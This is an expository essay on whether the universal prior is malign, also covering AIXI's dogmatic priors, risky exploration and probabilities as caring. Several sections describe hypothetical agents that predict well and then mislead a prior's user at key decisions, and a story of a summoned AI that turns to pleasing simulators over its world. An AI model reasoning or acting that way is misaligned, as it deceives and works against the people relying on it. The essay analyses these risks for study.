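The agents get their advantage by concentrating on data that someone feeds to a universal prior before an important decision. A program could perhaps describe that class of data directly, simulate universes to find examples, and print them without misleading anyone. If it were short enough, this program would have the same advantage as the agents.

One critic put rough numbers on the comparison. The direct description gets 30 bits. The agents' route gets 96, made up as follows:

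- 18 for the agents to evolve
- 18 for the output not to start before they can control it
- 40 for them to guess the output channel
- 15 for them to decide to imitate data like the user's
- 5 for them to decide to mislead

On these figures, the program without misleading agents has 2^66 times as much weight as the one with them. But the critic was very uncertain about every item. Adding up the low ends and the high ends of the ranges separately gives 47 to 277 bits for the agents and 18 to 100 bits for the direct description.

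Christiano doubts that the direct description can be so short. It has to specify the universal prior in the language of the machine that defines that prior, and even simple languages tend to need long interpreters for themselves. Tromp's 232-bit interpreter provides some support for this. Christiano also thinks a pattern that agents deliberately made conspicuous should be easier to describe than an "important decision".

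The critic replies that the agents face the same overhead, because they also have to work out how the user's prior behaves. A universe that can produce intelligent life can probably produce computers as well, so it isn't obvious that life is the simpler way to get those calculations done. Nobody has written either program, so both sides are relying on intuitions about their lengths.

### Agents who cannot compute the prior

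Another objection is that the universal prior is incomputable. The agents live inside a program, so they can carry out only computable procedures and can't simulate a universe in which someone consults the exact prior. They might be able to influence that prior, but without understanding what its users will do. If the user has only a computable approximation, the agents can simulate its use. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow, so the agents might be unable to influence the approximation.

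The approximation also creates a problem of self-reference if it includes the agents' program, because the agents then have to simulate a user who is, in effect, simulating them. Suppose their universe devotes one step in a million to this simulation. After a trillion steps of their own history, the simulated universe has reached only its millionth step, and the copy of the agents inside it is even further behind. The agents therefore see the user read their output only long after they had to write it.

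Defenders reply that the agents don't need an exact simulation. An expert on a government panel can often guess which arguments will persuade the officials without simulating the government. Similarly, the agents could reason about which kinds of users are common and what data they are likely to have. The agents can also approximate the prior's values from below.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the agents also have to match the user's data precisely enough to keep their weight. General knowledge about governments is enough to choose a persuasive argument but not to reproduce a camera's record bit by bit, and the agents lose more bits on any detail they have to guess. If the direct hypothesis predicts the record perfectly and the agents give each of a million bits a probability of 99.9%, they lose about 1,443 bits. They would then need a saving far larger than any in the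 illustrative table.

A more modest version of the objection is that the scenario is unclear. The argument involves a user who has access to an incomputable prior, but people who discuss it rarely explain how the user has that access. What the user actually has determines whether agents can predict the user's decisions and whether they would care about them.

### Limits on program length and running time

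The situation is clearer for an approximation that limits program length and running time. The loss bound still holds for any predictor that fits within the limits, and no agents will evolve if the time limit is short. For example, the programs in the BrainPhoque experiments ran far too briefly to simulate a universe containing agents, so the argument about evolved agents is no reason to distrust an approximation like that.

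A much higher time limit could readmit the agents, and a limit low enough to exclude them may also exclude the direct hypothesis, because simulating our universe in full detail takes an immense amount of computation. Under a strict limit, the best remaining programs would be shortcuts that predict the data without simulating all the physics. One of them might be a reasoner with its own aims, written directly into the program rather than evolved. The loss bound doesn't exclude this, because such a reasoner could predict almost everything correctly and err only where its predictions affected decisions it cared about.

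A softer method is the speed prior, which adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time. If the agents take a billion times as long as the direct hypothesis, their extra penalty is only about 30 bits, which would just cancel their lead under the invented numbers for machine D. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs could be dangerous too. A program might save time by searching for a neural network and using the first one that works, even if that network is slower than necessary. The network's unnecessary computation could then serve some other aim.

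### Whether the problem is peculiar to this prior

In a review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead later threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and can work out which agents are likely to exist in other universes. She therefore thinks it would be a mistake to blame the problem on the strangeness of the universal prior.

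She illustrates this with a story in which wizards summon an extremely intelligent being to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, but can't explain why it is the summoned being rather than a wizard or a milkmaid. It then realises that agents in many simple universes would want to simulate a world from exactly its point of view. Being in such a simulation explains its observations better than the ordinary laws do, so it starts trying to please the simulators.

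The story depends on what Kosoy calls Cartesianism, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. A Cartesian predictor's hypotheses have to explain a stream of observations, and a physical theory doesn't do this until someone adds a rule connecting the physical world to that stream. In the comparison of bits, this rule is the part that finds and reads the camera. The simulators' hypothesis can specify the rule in fewer bits because the simulators have arranged their output to match the stream.

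A commenter replied that people don't behave like the being in the story, since no argument about simulators would persuade most of them to harm their families. The commenter added that a cautious AI could stop and ask for help when its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that people do act on beliefs about heaven and hell. She also thinks an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, while one that ignored small conflicts would follow the simulators, because their hypothesis would seem overwhelmingly more probable. This last step assumes that the comparison in bits favors their hypothesis. Kosoy says her case is informal and leaves a mathematical treatment to future work.

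One sceptic changed his mind about part of the argument for a related reason. He had thought that if a universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, its users should take that possibility seriously too, in which case nobody is attacking them. He later noticed that the prior leaves out something its users know, which is that a predictor somewhere in the universe is receiving the data. The prior does not favour data from a camera attached to a computer over data from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The direct hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to single out the camera, while a hypothesis about agents who care only about decision-makers already contains much of that information.

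He now accepts that this could give the agents an unfair advantage, but still doubts that they would win in practice. They would have to evolve in a simple universe, care about other universes, and coordinate with any similar agents, and even then their lead might be small.

This diagnosis suggests conditioning the prior on the fact that the data belong to someone using the prior to help make an important decision. The direct hypothesis would then get the same reduction in length as the agents. With the invented numbers for machine D, a reduction of 200 bits would bring the direct hypothesis down to 450 bits, while the agents would still need 620. But nobody has turned this fact into a precise instruction.

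### What the argument can establish without measurement

Part of the comparison would become more exact if someone wrote a program in Tromp's language that simulated a universe where agents evolved. The program's length would set a minimum for that universe's weight on Tromp's machine. For instance, a 500-bit program would guarantee a weight of at least 2^(−500). Showing that the agents would interfere and would choose this user's data would still require an argument about their motives.

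Finding a program can raise the known minimum weight of a hypothesis, but there is no corresponding way to find a maximum. To show that misleading agents have little weight, someone would have to rule out every short program that might contain them, including programs that have run for a very long time without printing anything. The direct hypothesis has the same problem, because a shorter description of our universe could always turn up. Finding programs therefore can't show whether the misleading agents or the direct hypothesis has more weight.

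Even without such measurements, the argument still shows that a good record and a loss bound don't exclude misleading agents, and that the agents need no extra code for their deception. It also shows that some changes would weaken them, such as a short time limit or a machine they can't guess. But it can't give the probability that a particular prior would mislead its user. If each side's total could be off by 50 bits either way, the odds between them could be off by a factor of up to 2^100 either way.

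Xu notes that if everyone distrusted the universal prior and refused to use it, the agents would have no decisions to influence and so no reason to interfere. The prior might then be safe, but only until people started to rely on it.

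## Judging the prior by the decisions it leads to

The weight a prior gives to a hypothesis may be hard to estimate, but a decision may not depend on its exact size. Two machines can lead to the same action even if their priors differ by a factor of a thousand. But even a very small difference between their predictions can lead to opposite actions, because decisions depend on the stakes as well as on probabilities.

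### A sensitivity test

Suppose an act gains 1 if some hypothesis is false and loses 10,000 if it is true. If the hypothesis has probability p, the act's expected value is:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10,000 = 1 − 10,001p

The act is therefore worth doing only if p is below 1/10,001, or about 2^(−13.3). Suppose the evaluator accepts a group of machines whose priors give the hypothesis probabilities from 2^(−10) to 2^(−20).

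| Probability of the hypothesis | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 1.00 | 9.77 | −8.77 |
| 2^(−13.3) | 1.00 | about 1 | about 0 |
| 2^(−20) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Scoring predictions would barely distinguish the machines at the two ends. If the hypothesis is false, the prior that gave it a probability of 2^(−10) loses only about 0.0014 bits more than the one that gave it 2^(−20). A difference of one bit would require about 700 separate cases like this one.

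Varying the stakes also helps. The act is worth taking under every prior in the group if the possible loss is 100 times the gain, and under none of them if it is 10 million times the gain. The choice of machine matters only when the possible loss is between about 1,000 and 1 million times the gain, so outside that range the evaluator can leave the choice open.

Finding the range of probabilities is the hard part. A known program sets only a minimum on a hypothesis's weight, so it can show that the act is too risky under a given machine's prior, but it cannot show that the act is safe.

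### Waiting, hedging and minimising regret

If the acceptable machines disagree, the evaluator can gather data before deciding. The prior that starts at 2^(−10) favours the act until the evidence reaches about 10 to 1 against the hypothesis. The prior that starts at 2^(−20) opposes the act until the evidence reaches about 105 to 1 for the hypothesis. A test that detects a true hypothesis 95% of the time, with false alarms 0.5% of the time, would bring the two priors into agreement whatever the result. A negative result counts about 20 to 1 against the hypothesis, so both priors would oppose the act. A positive result counts 190 to 1 for it, so both would favour the act.

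However, the value of the test depends on the reference machine. Taking the test raises the expected value from 0 to about 0.51 under the first prior, but adds only about 0.004 under the second. If taking the test also subtracts 0.1 from the expected value, then testing is better under the first prior and acting immediately is better under the second, so the decision to gather data also depends on the machine.

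Waiting also assumes that the test is safe and that the hypothesis predicts something unusual before the decision. A hypothesis in which agents predict well until the decision and then mislead the user would pass every earlier test.

Another option is to hedge by averaging the machines' probabilities. With equal weights on the two extreme machines, the hypothesis has a probability of about 2^(−11), and the act's expected value is −3.9. The average favours the act only if the machine that gives 2^(−10) has less than about 10% of the weight. Hedging therefore tends to lead to the same decision as the machine that gives a disaster the highest probability, unless that machine has very little weight. The weights are a hyperprior, which someone also has to choose.

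An evaluator who doesn't want to put weights on machines can minimise the worst regret. A choice's regret on a given machine is how far its expected value falls below that of the best choice. Acting has a regret of 8.77 on the first machine and refusing has a regret of 0.99 on the second, so refusing has the smaller worst regret. If the act is divisible, as an investment is, doing about 10% of it minimises the worst regret, at 0.89.

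This rule needs no hyperprior, but it depends heavily on which machines are in the group. Adding one machine that gives the hypothesis a probability of 2^(−5) reduces the recommended share from 10% to 0.3%. If the group contains every universal machine, the probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the recommended share depends only on the stakes and falls to about 0.01%.

Even a single universal prior can leave a decision open, because it is a semimeasure and some of its probability is missing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to interpret the missing probability: as the chance that the sequence ends, or as a defect in the predictor. Under the second interpretation, the semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions that divide the missing part in different ways.

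The difference can determine whether a bet is worth taking. In the miniature example from the beginning, a zero had a probability of 4/6 and a one had 1/6, which left a gap of 1/6. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the next bit is a zero and loses 3 if it is a one. If the gap is the probability that the sequence ends and nobody pays, the bet is worth 4/6 − 3/6, or about 0.17. If a cautious bettor instead assumes the worst distribution in the set, a one has a probability of 2/6 and the bet is worth 4/6 − 6/6, or about −0.33.

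### An agent that plans with a universal prior

So far, the evaluator has made one choice at a time. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that uses a universal prior to make a whole lifetime of choices. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which determine the probabilities of observations and rewards given the actions so far.

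A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Its value in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, with later rewards usually counting for less. The scale runs from 0, for no reward ever, to 1, for the maximum reward at every step. Mixing all the environments with positive weights gives a universal mixture:

ξ = Σ w_ν · ν

Here w_ν is the prior weight of environment ν. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, this means that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, but AIXI doesn't necessarily get the highest reward in every environment.

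A passive predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the invariance theorem can limit the total extra prediction error caused by a bad reference machine. But AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes an action look terrible, it may never take that action and so never get evidence that the prior was wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI therefore can't have an invariance theorem.

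### The dogmatic prior

Their main construction starts with any universal mixture ξ, however natural, and any computable policy π, however foolish. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They then choose a small number ε and form a new mixture:

ξ′ = (1/2) · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

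The new mixture is still universal because it gives positive weight to everything in ξ. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to π to avoid hell.

Suppose there are two buttons and π always presses the left one. The left button gives an average reward of 0.1, the right button would actually give 1, and ε is 0.01.

1. As long as the agent presses left, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the odds between them never change. ν keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the weight, or about 99%, and ξ keeps about 1%.
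2. If the agent keeps pressing left, it expects 0.1, because ν and ξ agree about what happens under π.
3. If it presses right, it expects nothing from ν. Even if ξ promised the maximum reward forever, the total would be at most 1% of 1, or 0.01.
4. Since 0.1 is greater than 0.01, the agent presses left. The next step presents the same comparison.

After a million presses, the agent still gives hell 99% of the weight. Yet its predictions have been excellent, because it predicts the left button's payments as well as ξ does. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy in the long run. But it may learn nothing about actions it doesn't take.

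The agent abandons π only if it expects π to earn almost no reward. In the online discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter imagines an agent with a prior like this that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its operators could try to change its behaviour by withholding all reward. But if ε is tiny, an occasional reward caused by a cosmic ray might be enough to keep it printing. With ε at 2^(−20), for example, an expected average of one full reward per million steps would be enough.

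People can have beliefs with the same structure. *In defense of open minded UDT* gives the example of an agent who thinks that a God who otherwise never intervenes will probably reward people after death for not eating apples. The agent avoids apples for life, and nothing that happens before death counts against the belief.

Leike and Hutter also show that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail at prediction. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π is right about every third bit. The agent will stick to π and average 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. This doesn't happen if the agent cares only about the next reward, because it then ignores any later loss from deviating from π.

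### Would a natural machine avoid the problem?

Leike and Hutter say that people should regard the machines behind these priors as unnatural. Requiring that an acceptable machine and a familiar one can imitate each other with short interpreters probably wouldn't exclude the machine behind the dogmatic prior, judging by the paper's limits on the lengths of these interpreters.

The dogmatic machine needs about −log₂ ε extra bits to imitate the original machine, or 7 bits when ε is 0.01. For the original to imitate the dogmatic one, the interpreter has to describe the original machine, the policy and ε. "Always press left" has a short description, and Tromp's machine can describe itself in 232 bits, so a dogmatic version of a machine like Tromp's might need only a few hundred bits, fewer than the 893 for Brainfuck.

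The requirement works better against Leike and Hutter's other example, the indifference prior, which is built for an agent that lives for exactly m steps. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the machine reads m random bits before the rest of the program, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the environment receives the opposite of the action the agent chose. Every sequence of actions then has the same chance of reaching the environment whatever the agent does, so all policies have equal value. But this machine needs m extra bits to imitate the original one, which is a million bits for an agent that lives for a million steps.

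Several people in the discussion expect the dogmatic problem to arise only in languages that someone designed to cause it, and suggest picking an ordinary language such as C++. They admit this is an instinct that nobody has proved. It's a plausible one, since someone deliberately put the weight of 1/2 on hell. But a prior based on an ordinary language also puts some weight on environments that punish unfamiliar actions, and nobody has calculated whether that weight is small enough to be harmless.

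### Pareto optimality and Legg–Hutter intelligence

Hutter had proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, which might seem to rule out such bad behaviour. One of these is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. If a rival policy does better than another in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. One can then define a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good as the first policy in every environment. Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that always takes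 the same action.

The other result concerns an intelligence score proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter. A policy's score is its average value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V_ν(π)

where V_ν(π) is the value of π in environment ν. The score measures how well an agent achieves goals across many environments, and AIXI gets the highest possible score. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that having the highest score is equivalent to another of Hutter's criteria, balanced Pareto optimality.

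AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if the same machine defines the agent's prior and the weights in the test. Suppose a test gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to 0 forever. Taking the good action scores above 0.999, and taking the bad one scores below 0.001. For any particular AIXI, one can choose the environment so that that agent's first action is the bad one.

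Leike and Hutter also prove that, on any given machine's test, some version of AIXI scores almost as badly as possible, and that every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine's test. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a choice of machine. So a high Legg–Hutter score is evidence for a prior only if the evaluator already has good reason to trust the machine that defines the test.

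### Making the agent explore

If the agent stays dogmatic because it never tries anything else, an obvious remedy is to make it explore. Several agents explore enough to guarantee asymptotic optimality. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value from its current position goes to zero with probability one in every computable environment. In the weak version, only the average gap has to go to zero. Neither version depends on the reference machine.

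Thompson sampling has the weak guarantee. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the true one for a while, and then draws again. In the button example, about one draw in 100 would come from ξ instead of the hell environment. Sooner or later, the agent would draw an environment where pressing right is best and press right. If it then received a reward, that would refute the hell hypothesis.

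Another agent, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes the agent Inq, which achieves the strong guarantee that Leike and Hutter listed as impossible, as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

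A weakness of these guarantees is that they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal from then on, since no other policy could do better there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that exploration of this kind is dangerous in general. If the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause or encounter the event or eventually lose access to it. Losing access means that the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than some fixed probability.

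If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. An agent with this guarantee has to keep trying everything, because some computable environment might reward an action that has failed many times before. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is less than 1%.

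Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from every mistake. In response, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help. The guarantee is modest, and part of the problem passes to the mentor, who needs some way to judge which experiments are safe.

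A participant in the discussion of dogmatic versions of AIXI suggested a similar fix, in which operators force the agent to try many actions during an early learning phase. Another replied that some bad priors would survive this training. For example, a prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the Sun, and no safe training could refute that hypothesis.

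The second participant also argued that no rate of exploration is right for every prior. Suppose two physical theories fit all the data so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether an agent should run it depends on how probable the first theory is. An agent with a good prior would already explore the right amount, so exploration can't replace the choice of prior. This seems right when mistakes are irreversible, but when they do little harm, forced exploration can correct a bad prior. For example, a dogmatic agent with two harmless buttons should try both.

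### Deriving probabilities from choices

Up to this point, decisions have served as a test of a prior that comes from somewhere else. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage reversed the order and derived probabilities from choices. He started with a person who can compare any two acts, where an act determines an outcome for every possible state of the world. He then required the person's preferences to satisfy several conditions:

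- The preferences form a consistent ranking. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect the choice between them.
- The person ranks outcomes in the same way whatever the state.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

With a few more technical conditions, Savage proved that the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with one particular probability distribution.

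The probabilities come from comparing bets. Suppose someone uses machine B and has seen a thousand zeros. For a £10 prize, they would rather bet on seven coin flips all landing heads than on bit 1,001 being a zero, but they would rather bet on the zero than on eight heads. Their probability for a zero is therefore between 1/256 and 1/128. Bets on more complicated combinations of flips would narrow this to B's exact figure, 1/129.

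Someone who uses A can also satisfy all of Savage's conditions. The theorem therefore shows that consistent choices imply some prior, but not which prior a person should have. We also can't be certain of a person's prior from their real choices, because they make only finitely many and many priors would fit.

The third condition causes another problem. A choice depends only on each state's probability multiplied by the value of the outcome there. If someone halves a state's probability, doubles the value of every outcome in that state, and then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one, every choice stays the same. Savage gets a unique probability only by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state.

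*Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) shows how easily this assumption fails. Someone who thinks hyperinflation has a 10% chance might still prefer a bet that pays one dollar if it doesn't happen over a bet that pays ten dollars if it does, because ten dollars would then buy very little. Matolcsi suggests imagining a prize that the event can't affect, such as a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. This works for hyperinflation, but less well for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because the bet then has to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation.

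### Probabilities as measures of caring

If choices can't fully separate probability from value, perhaps the prior is partly a matter of value. Wei Dai considers this in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, where he compares four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds:

1. Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
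3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem for all four interpretations. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but anyone who inspects a universal prior could work out which machine defined it, and it's unclear where that information came from. Evolution may have built useful assumptions into human brains, but if evolution resembles Bayesian learning, it needed its own prior, which raises the same question. Dai leans towards the fourth interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

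This view has a counterpart to ordinary Bayesian updating. The earlier predictor gave "always zero" a weight of 0.1 and "fair coin" a weight of 0.9. Suppose those numbers instead measure how much someone cares about a world with only zeros and about a large collection of worlds with every possible series of coin flips. After five zeros, the person's choices can still affect the all-zeros world, but only 1/32 of the worlds in the collection. The weights that matter for the next choice are therefore 0.1 and 0.028, or 78% and 22% of the total, which match the probabilities from Bayes' rule. The person still cares about each world as much as before, but the observations have changed which worlds they can influence.

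On this interpretation, no record could show that a machine is wrong. Someone who uses B cares 128 times as much about the world where the zeros stop as about the world where they continue. If bit 1,001 is a zero, they learn only that they are in the world they cared about less. They may lose a bet there, but they accepted that loss to do better in the other world.

Inconsistent preferences could still count against the choice of machine, for example if the person preferred the bet on seven heads to the bet on a zero, the bet on a zero to the bet on eight heads, and the bet on eight heads to the bet on seven. A mistake in calculating what their prior implies could also count against it. Dai explains wishful thinking as a mistake of this kind, which people make because expecting good things feels rewarding.

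Most importantly, the machine might not match what the person cares about on reflection. Adding a single instruction to machine A can reduce the probability of another zero from 99.2% to about 3%. Few people would say that they care more about the world where the zeros stop because it now has a shorter codeword. The dogmatic prior is an even clearer mismatch, since it would suit only someone who cared roughly 100 times as much about worlds that punish any departure from π as about all other worlds together. Anyone who builds an agent to act for other people would also have to ask what those people care about.

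### Objections to the caring view

A commenter on Dai's post asks why anyone would keep a preference for simple worlds if there is no fact about which world is real. The commenter suggests it would be more pleasant to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replies that people don't care only about those worlds. He asks whether someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would start spending all their money on lottery tickets. If not, they already care more about worlds where lotteries work normally.

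The commenter thought this was a good point but said that wishing had never worked in his experience, which seemed like evidence about the world, not his preferences. Someone who holds the caring view can answer that there are worlds where wishing failed until today and works from now on. This is the problem of bit 1,001 again, and the caring view only changes the question from "what will happen?" to "which worlds matter?"

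Another objection is that caring about something differs from believing it. In *Terminal and instrumental beliefs*, a commenter imagines someone who cares only about universes where God exists. It would be strange to say that this person is certain God exists, especially if they live in a universe without God. A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* argues that how likely something is and which bets would win are different ideas, even if they always lead to the same numbers. People also want reasons for their bets, and expecting an event seems to be one.

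Dai's interpretation can reproduce all the person's choices, so this objection can't show that it leads to bad decisions. But the interpretation does lack part of what people wanted from a prior, because someone who asks whether the Sun will rise tomorrow usually isn't asking how much to care about worlds where it does. In a 2001 email discussion, *relevance of the real measure*, a participant raised the opposite difficulty for the view that some worlds are objectively more real. If people could ignore how real a world is when forming their preferences, it's unclear what difference it would make for some worlds to be more real.

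The caring view also gives no special support to universal priors. In a later essay, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi accepts that the weights are a matter of values but denies that his own follow mathematical simplicity. He could just as well rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving half the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. He estimates that only about 0.1% of what he cares about depends on simplicity. He adds that people who choose a simplicity prior have already seen how well simple physical laws work, so they aren't starting from ignorance.

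Even so, he expects to act mostly as though simple laws govern the world. He would expect a dramatic world to contain dragons, and he hasn't seen any. For the rest of his values, he allows a 0.1% chance that the best way to serve them is through a world that looks simple, then divides this by four because such explanations are far-fetched. The result is about 0.025%, compared with the 0.1% of his values that directly favor simple worlds, so about 80% of his influence concerns simple worlds. After further adjustments, he puts the figure at about 99%, though he admits that the numbers are "kind of made up".

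By his reasoning, people with very different values could still agree about most practical decisions, because they all see the same orderly world. This doesn't help with machines A and B, though, because after a thousand zeros, a person's influence is still divided between the two worlds in proportion to how much they cared about each at the start.
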